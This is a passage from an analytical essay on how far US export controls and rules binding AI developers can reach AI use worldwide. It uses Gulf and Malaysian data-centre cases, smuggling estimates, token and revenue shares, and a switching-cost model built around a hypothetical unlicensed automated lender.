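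The United States used its control over chips to reward an ally and keep China out. ServerNews, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the exemption followed Emirati help to the United States in its war with Iran. Before the exemption, Microsoft and OpenAI had waited months for licences to bring chips into the Emirates.

By September the first phase was still under construction, with 200 megawatts due to come online by the end of the year. Reuters' sources said the UAE would probably spread the later phases across several sites, because Iran had attacked the Gulf states with missiles and drones. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted six months later. G42 said construction was going as planned. A customer choosing a permissive state has to consider the risk of physical attack as well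 as the law.

### Humain and the conditions on chip licences

Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, plans more than 6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and hopes to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to the newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. One planned 500-megawatt site is a partnership with Elon Musk's xAI. Others could serve Saudi and foreign customers without an American operator.

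Humain's supply of chips is far below what it plans to buy. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, reports that on the day Humain announced it would buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000, about 6 per cent. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a plan for about 27,000 chips, with the first phase to start before the end of the year and large deployments from mid-2027. Most of Humain's announced capacity therefore did not exist in late 2026. Saudi Arabia did not receive the exemption that the UAE got in July, so Humain still depends on individual licences.

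Licences can require a buyer to supervise its customers. When BIS began considering some chip sales to China in January 2026, it required buyers to screen their customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. Applicants also had to list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. An independent laboratory had to test each shipment before it left the United States.

In principle BIS could attach a condition that a Gulf data centre must refuse lenders who are breaking the law in their borrowers' countries. That would let the United States influence a data centre that no American company operates. But BIS would have to justify the condition on grounds of national security or foreign policy. The conditions BIS has published are mainly about military use, diversion and customers from adversary countries. The lender could probably rent a few servers from G42 or Humain without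 either company breaking those conditions.

Congress could tighten the supply of chips. Hancock reports that Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer urged it in November to pass several bills on chip controls, including the Chip Security Act, which would require ways to verify where exported chips are. Some lawmakers want to put such measures in the annual defence bill. None of these measures would make it illegal for the lender to rent a chip that stayed where the seller said it was.

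### Saudi Arabia's draft law on foreign-governed data centres

In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's technology regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law, which would let foreign law govern some data centres there. A foreign government could have a "private hub" for its own use, under its own law and with protections similar to an embassy's. In an "extended hub", a company could run a data centre under a foreign state's law if that state and Saudi Arabia had an agreement. In a "virtual hub", a provider in Saudi Arabia would store customers' content under the law of a foreign state that the Saudi authorities had approved.

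The consultation closed in May 2025, and the draft's current status is unclear. Bahrain has had a narrower law since 2018. When a foreign cloud customer keeps data in Bahraini data centres, it applies the law of the customer's home country to that data.

The Saudi draft seems to invite jurisdiction shopping because a host state would offer customers a choice of law without requiring them to move there. The virtual hub would interest the lender most, because if the approved list included a country with weak rules on access to financial records, the lender might be able to keep its loan files away from its own regulator. But the law governing those files would not determine who may lend to whom.

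The draft could even extend the home states' reach. If an American company ran an extended hub under US law, Saudi Arabia would be consenting to authority that US courts now have to claim through the operator's nationality. US export controls would still apply in every type of hub, because they apply to the chips regardless of which law Saudi Arabia chooses for the data.

### Chinese companies and American chips in Malaysia

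Malaysia has 117 data centres, with the largest concentration in Johor, next to Singapore. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing accounted for 35 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. Some of the demand comes from Chinese companies, which have been unable to import the most advanced American chips since 2022. They instead lease computing power from data centres in South-East Asia that can legally use those chips.

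Rental was generally lawful because US export law did not treat it as an export. Buying chips through a Malaysian subsidiary was less clearly lawful. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that BIS introduced its headquarters-based licence requirement in November 2023 and later moved it to the part of the regulations that the AI Diffusion Rule amended. When the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, the older requirement could easily seem to have lapsed too.

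BIS (2026) said in guidance on 31 May that the requirement had never lapsed. By then, Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries may have bought hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Tom's Hardware, which relies on one source quoted in the South China Morning Post. Tom's Hardware describes the purchases as legal, but BIS's position implies that many of them needed a licence. BIS allowed legitimate operators to keep using and servicing the chips "until further notice".

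| What a Chinese company does | US law in 2025 | US law at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rents chips from a Malaysian operator | Generally lawful | Operator needs a licence if the volume is significant |
| Buys chips through a Malaysian subsidiary | Licence required, according to BIS, but widely misunderstood | Licence required |
| Moves chips on to China without a licence | Unlawful | Unlawful |

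The change in the first row comes from BIS's November rule on rented computing. On 24 November the United States added Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, and six related companies to its trade blacklist. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that one of them, Speedmatrix, had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre belonging to the Malaysian group YTL.

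Malaysia has often said that it recognises only United Nations sanctions, but it has cooperated closely with the United States over chips. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to send advanced American AI chips out of the country. On 12 November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of such chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). Six days later, he said operators should comply with the new US restrictions (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). After the US blacklisted the seven companies, the government advised data centres not to host them, lease them space or serve them (CNA, *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, 2026).

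Banks reacted before BIS announced its rule. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, cites banking executives who said about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled. A former manager of one Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity already signed for in South-East Asia might never be built. Both estimates come from unnamed industry sources during a scare, so the eventual loss may be much smaller. Others in the industry expected less harm to data centres with a broader range of customers, such as social media and online shopping companies.

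The Malaysian case is some of the best evidence for the argument from concentration. In less than a month, and with the host government's help, the United States changed the behaviour of data centres that American companies do not own or operate. It could do so because the data centres' operators and lenders want a future supply of chips. But Malaysia had no strong reason to protect Megaspeed, and the United States was its largest foreign investor. Malaysia might resist a US demand to turn away ordinary local businesses.

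The new rules would not stop the lender, because it has no Chinese parent, and a Malaysian operator that lost its Chinese customers might especially welcome the lender's business.

### How many chips do smugglers divert?

Smugglers move some chips out of the places where the United States allowed them to go. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. That is about 3 per cent of the AI computing power that chipmakers had sold worldwide, but it equals more than half of Chinese companies' recorded holdings.

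At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted that the company's advanced chips were being smuggled into China, which he had long denied. His admission removes the main public objection to estimates of the smuggling, though it does not help to measure how many chips were smuggled. Huang still maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

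Huang's testimony also showed how little a chipmaker may know about its customers. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later discovered that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to look into some of the chips in its data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, seventeen months before the US government blacklisted the company. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

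Lawmakers worry about lawful-looking access as well as smuggling. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Remote access and smuggling are separate enforcement problems because a rented chip stays in a known building, where its operator can cut off the customer. Once a smuggler has taken a chip to China, US officials have no operator to instruct, and Nvidia may not know where the chip is.

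The estimates suggest that chip controls are a less reliable check on jurisdiction shopping in general. If buyers can divert hundreds of thousands of chips while the US government treats preventing it as a national security priority, a weaker rule about consumer lending would be much easier to evade. A lender would not need to smuggle chips, though, because it can openly rent or buy the few it needs.

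### Can a host state refuse?

A state that defied the United States would keep the chips already in its data centres. Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switch. The state would lose access to new chips, and perhaps to repairs, spare parts and software updates. In its May guidance, BIS treated permission to service chips as something it could withdraw, which gives the United States some power over chips already exported.

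The effect of cutting off a host state's chip supply grows with time. If a host had 35,000 chips when deliveries stopped and 5 per cent of them failed each year, it would still have about 27,000 after five years. But if the world's total computing power kept tripling every year, as it has recently, the host's share would fall to less than half a per cent of its original level. A state that wants to train frontier models cannot accept such a decline. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have built their plans around years of further deliveries, which helps to explain why they accept American conditions.

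A state that only wants to sell ordinary computing services could manage much longer. Twenty-seven thousand ageing chips could run a very large number of lending agents, and open-weight models that work on them today would keep working without updates. Security flaws would accumulate, and new models might need software the old chips could not run, but neither problem would do much to stop the lender.

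In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) compare companies that sell "sovereign" AI to governments with the American and British oil companies that once held concessions in the Middle East. They argue that in both cases a foreign company can keep control of something the host government regards as its own. The oil-producing states eventually nationalised the industry and kept the profits. A host could seize a data centre too, but the comparison is weaker there because an oil field can produce for decades, while an AI data centre needs new chips every few years. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the oil was already in the host's territory, whereas AI companies bring their product from abroad.

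Domestic operators make refusal easier. They ran 19 per cent of AI investment outside the United States in the data that Richardson and colleagues collected, and countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa had more than $10 billion in projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. Aleria, a domestic operator in Abu Dhabi, was deploying 16,000 Nvidia chips in August 2026, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026). But Aleria was not among the companies that BIS exempted in July, so it presumably needed a licence. Its expansion also includes a data centre in the United States, so even a domestic operator can have a great deal to lose there.

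A host that used Chinese chips would escape US law more completely. ServerNews reports that Huawei has tried to sell its accelerators to the UAE. For now, Huawei makes far too few to equip many foreign data centres, and China needs most of them itself. If Chinese production grew enough to supply exports, a host could gradually replace its American chips, and the United States would lose much of its influence over new supply. China might then set its own conditions.

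Rather than wait for that, the lender can look in a permissive state for a local operator that already has enough chips and does not expect to need many more. To stop the lender there, the United States or the lender's own country would have to persuade the host government to act.

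## How much of the world's AI use is bound in practice?

If the United States required developers to train their models to refuse to issue loans without human approval, the rule would cover the lender's use of a US model. That use would be captive only if no model outside the rule could do the job.

No such US rule exists, so the covered share for automated lending is currently zero. The published data can only show how much AI use the United States could cover if it regulated its own developers. That share is somewhere between a fifth and a half of the world's use when measured in tokens, and probably three-quarters or more when measured in revenue.

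### Counting tokens

Nobody publishes a worldwide count of AI use, but several large providers disclose how many tokens they process. In May 2026, Google's models were processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's programming interface, which other companies' software uses, processed nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October. OpenAI said in March that its programming interfaces processed more than 15 billion a minute.

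ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reported over 180 trillion tokens a day for its Doubao models in June, according to 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) puts China's total that month at over 500 trillion a day.

| What the figure counts | Date | Tokens a day | Use in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | May 2026 | 107 trillion | Added |
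| Google, programming interface | October 2026 | 46 trillion | Left out, because the row above includes this kind of use |
| OpenAI, programming interfaces | March 2026 | 22 trillion | Added |
| ByteDance, Doubao models | June 2026 | 180 trillion | Left out, because China's total should include it |
| China, national total | June 2026 | 500 trillion | Added |

The two American figures add up to about 130 trillion tokens a day, so the US share is

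130 / (130 + 500) ≈ 21 per cent.

That share is too low because the sum leaves out ChatGPT and everything from Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. ChatGPT had most of the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) mentions. If the missing American use were as large as the disclosed use, the share would rise to 34 per cent. To reach half, American providers would need another 370 trillion tokens a day, nearly three times what Google and OpenAI disclosed.

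The Chinese total is uncertain too. China's National Data Administration counted 100 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2025 and 140 trillion in March 2026, according to Xinhua's *중국 AI 컴퓨팅 파워 '보편화' 급물살...2년 새 토큰 호출량 1천 배 폭발* (2026). The count grew by 40 per cent in that quarter and by more than 250 per cent in the next. Use may have risen that fast, since agents read far more text than chatbots do, but officials may also have started to count more kinds of use. Using the March figure for China would raise the US share from 21 per cent to 48 per cent.

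Companies do not all count tokens the same way. OpenAI's Sam Altman has put the world average at about 100,000 tokens per person per month, The American Bazaar reports. For 8.2 billion people, that comes to 820 trillion a month, a quarter of what Google alone reported in May. Altman also said that the heaviest user at OpenAI consumes about 100 billion a month, a million times the average. Token shares therefore depend heavily on which providers a fairly small number of very heavy users choose.

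None of these counts includes models that companies run on their own servers. A Chinese official said people had downloaded the country's open-weight models more than 10 billion times, according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). Downloads are a poor guide to use, because software often fetches the same model repeatedly and many copies are never run. But the downloads make it likely that every estimate of covered use is somewhat too high.

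### Counting revenue

American providers look much stronger when measured by revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached $40 billion in July 2026, according to Sacra's *OpenAI*, and Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic's was approaching $45 billion by May, for a combined total of nearly $85 billion. Annualised revenue scales up a recent period to a full year, so it exceeds actual sales when a company is growing. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, for example, is equivalent to only $27 billion a year. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

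Other omissions make $85 billion too low. OpenAI reports sales of its models through Microsoft's cloud after deducting Microsoft's share, according to Sacra's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle*. The sum also omits Google, whose cloud division had revenue of $30.7 billion in the third quarter. Kanchwala, in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, does not separate AI from the division's ordinary storage and computing, so there is no reliable AI figure to add.

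China has no comparable national figure, but a rough one is possible. ByteDance charges 6 yuan per million tokens for text that its Doubao 2.1 Pro model reads. Suppose customers paid that price for a fifth of China's 500 trillion daily tokens. Chinese providers would earn 600 million yuan a day, or about $31 billion a year at 7 yuan to the dollar, and the US share of revenue would be

85 / (85 + 31) ≈ 73 per cent.

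If customers paid for only a tenth, the US share would be about 84 per cent. Even a tenth may be too high. 证券时报 reports that models on China's public clouds processed 1,944 trillion tokens in 2025, an average of about 5 trillion a day. The national total was 100 trillion a day by the end of the year. Usage grew quickly during 2025, so the average understates the final months, but the gap suggests that Chinese companies ran most of the tokens inside their own products.

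Many of those products are free. More than 200 million people use ByteDance's Doubao app every day, yet it reportedly brings in less than 1 million yuan a day, mostly from shopping commissions, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026). That is around $50 million a year, or about 0.1% of OpenAI's annualised revenue.

Price explains much of the remaining difference. ByteDance says Doubao 2.1 Pro costs nearly 80 per cent less than Anthropic's frontier model. If an American provider charges five times as much per token as a Chinese one and both earn the same revenue, the Chinese provider processes 83 per cent of their combined tokens. ByteDance's volume also includes video generation, which has grown quickly.

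For a rule about business conduct, revenue is probably the better measure, because it gives little weight to free chat and more to work that companies pay for. But neither measure counts decisions. At the 22,000 tokens per application assumed earlier for the lender's agent, a million loan applications would take 22 billion tokens, which Google's API processes in about 40 seconds. All unlawful automated lending could therefore move from American to Chinese models without visibly changing either share.

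### What OpenRouter's figures can show

News reports often present the weekly rankings from the model marketplace OpenRouter as figures for global use. The table's August totals come from Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026), the September totals from China Daily's *Chinese models lead in weekly global AI usage* (2026), and the November totals from EconoTimes' *China's AI Models Record 165.94 Trillion Token Calls as Global Volume Rises* (2026). The EconoTimes report does not name OpenRouter, but it continues the OpenRouter count of consecutive weeks in which Chinese models have led.

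| Week in 2026 | Chinese models | US models | Chinese share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–9 August | 34.25 trillion | 9.17 trillion | 79% |
| 21–27 September | 62.22 trillion | 14.2 trillion | 81% |
| 23–29 November | 165.94 trillion | 13.94 trillion | 92% |

These figures cover only a small part of global AI use. OpenRouter processed 252 trillion tokens in the November week, about half of what China alone reportedly used in a single day in June. US models handled about 2 trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter that week, roughly 3 per cent of the 68 trillion a day that Google and OpenAI processed directly through their own programming interfaces, by their latest figures.

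A company that has settled on Claude or GPT can buy it directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, or through its usual cloud provider. Software developers who instead use OpenRouter, because it makes switching between models easy, are unusually likely to choose cheap Chinese models.

Their willingness to switch also makes the figures unstable. Use of US models more than doubled in the August week. In the November week it fell by 27 per cent, while use of Chinese models rose by 49 per cent. In September an anonymous model called Space Bunny Alpha processed nearly 14 trillion tokens in its first few days, almost as many as all the identified US models that week. Some testers suspected that the Chinese company MiniMax had built it. By late November, models that EconoTimes attributes to neither country accounted for 72 trillion tokens a week. Counting them lowers the Chinese share of traffic from 92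 per cent to 66 per cent.

These figures also leave open whose servers ran the models. Most of the leading Chinese models in August had open weights, but no published breakdown appears to show how much of their traffic went to American or European hosts. The answer could change the result completely. If *h* is the share of the Chinese models' tokens that US or European hosts processed, then the share of the August traffic within reach of US or European law, through either the developer or the host, was

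(9.17 + 34.25*h*) / 43.42.

If Western hosts carried none of the Chinese models' traffic (*h* = 0), 21 per cent of the total was within reach. That share rises to 61 per cent if they carried half of the traffic and to 100 per cent if they carried all of it. They would have needed to carry only 37 per cent to bring half of the total within reach. But *h* may have been low that August week, because the most-used model, DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, was new, and a new model's maker may be the only company running it in the first days after release.

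OpenRouter is an American company, so a US rule for marketplaces could cover all of its traffic, whoever runs the models. But very little of that traffic would have to stay on OpenRouter, because customers could open accounts directly with DeepSeek.

The marketplace data also allow a rough estimate of use outside China, which is more relevant to a lender whose borrowers live elsewhere. Chinese models processed about 24 trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter in late November. If that were all their foreign use, the 130 trillion disclosed by US providers would be 84 per cent of the total. If their foreign use were three times as large, the US share would be about 65 per cent. Both figures count only part of American use, and the American data are several months older than the Chinese, so the true share could well be higher. Most AI use outside China therefore probably passes through American developers,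 but it is doubtful that most use worldwide does when measured in tokens.

### How much covered use is captive?

To see why a large covered share can contain little captive use, suppose a task needs a model no more than *m* months behind the frontier. If *m* is 18, the best model from a year and a half ago is good enough. Suppose also that the best unbound models, those outside the rule's reach, trail the frontier by *L* months. The task is captive only when *m* is less than *L*.

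The task shares in the next table are invented. The ordinary mix might describe business use in general, and the demanding mix might describe use by customers of an expensive frontier model.

| *m* | Possible example | Ordinary mix | Demanding mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | Finding unknown flaws in well-tested software | 5% | 20% |
| 3 to under 6 months | Running a long programming project | 10% | 20% |
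| 6 to under 12 months | Drafting an unusual contract | 20% | 25% |
| 12 months or more | Assessing a loan application | 65% | 35% |

For any value of *L*, the captive share is the sum of the rows in which *m* is smaller.

| *L* | Captive in the ordinary mix | Captive in the demanding mix |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5% | 20% |
| 6 months | 15% | 40% |
| 12 months | 35% | 65% |

Most estimates of how far open-weight models trail fall within this range of *L*. With a lag of six months and the ordinary mix, 15 per cent of covered use is captive. If American developers supplied 80 per cent of the use outside China, only 12 per cent of that use would be both covered and captive. The lender's use is not captive at any of the three lags.

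The lag *L* depends on which models the rule leaves unbound. Under the June order against Anthropic, *L* was close to zero for many tasks, because customers could use other American models. A rule for all US developers would not cover Chinese, French and existing open-weight models, so *L* would be several months. To make *L* much larger, the United States would need other governments to adopt the same rule and stop new open-weight releases.

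The lender's use would not become captive even if every developer stopped publishing weights today and the open-weight models already in circulation never improved. As the frontier advanced, *L* would grow by one month every month, but so would *m*, because assessing a loan application would not get harder. If an existing open-weight model can do the job now, *m* is at least as large as *L* and would remain so.

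By the same reasoning, most tasks are captive only temporarily if unbound models keep pace. If *L* stays at 6 months, a fixed task with an *m* of 2 today will have an *m* of 6 in four months and stop being captive.

In competitive tasks, by contrast, users may always need a model close to the frontier because their opponents' models also improve. Someone attacking a bank's software faces defenders who use better models each year, and a trader competes with other traders' models. For such tasks *m* stays low, and a rule for frontier developers could bind these users for as long as unbound models trail the frontier.

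### Why determined users leave first

Users do not leave a supplier just because an adequate substitute exists. They have to rewrite software, test the new model, retrain staff and perhaps negotiate a new contract. We can expect a user to leave when

*E* + *P* > *S* + *G*,

where *E* is the gain from escaping the rule, *P* is the saving from a cheaper model, *S* is the cost of switching and *G* is the value lost because the new model performs worse. If a task is captive, *G* is large enough to prevent the move. The figures below are again invented and cover one year.

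| User | *E* | *P* | *S* | *G* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank with a small consumer loans desk | $20,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 | Stays |
| The lender, whose business depends on automated loans | $2,000,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 | Leaves |
| Software company that makes no loans | $0 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | Leaves |

The bank would gain too little from avoiding the rule to pay for the move, so it accepts the refusal built into its American model and has an employee approve each loan. The software company has no interest in lending law and leaves to save money. If many companies leave for the same reason, covered use shrinks even though nobody is trying to escape a rule, and the next rule for American developers reaches fewer people.

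A rule can bind nearly all users and still prevent little of the conduct it forbids. For example, 1,000 lenders might all use American models. Of these, 780 do not want to automate their approvals. Another 200 would each issue 200 automated loans a year if their model allowed it, but would not change suppliers to do it. The remaining 20 have built their business on automation and each issue 10,000 automated loans a year.

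Once American models refuse, the 200 casual lenders give up and the 20 determined ones leave. The rule still covers 98 per cent of lenders and has stopped 91 per cent of those who would have broken it, but it has prevented only 40,000 of 240,000 forbidden loans, or 17 per cent. If each determined lender issued no more loans than a casual one, the rule would have prevented 91 per cent of them. The result therefore depends on how much of the forbidden activity a few specialists carry out. That share may be high for fraud or large-scale hacking, and could be quite low for something like careless handling of job applications.

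Governments can make switching more expensive by regulating hosts and marketplaces as well as developers. That would keep more users like the bank and the software company from leaving. But even if it doubled the lender's switching cost to $200,000, the lender would still be more than $1.8 million better off after leaving.
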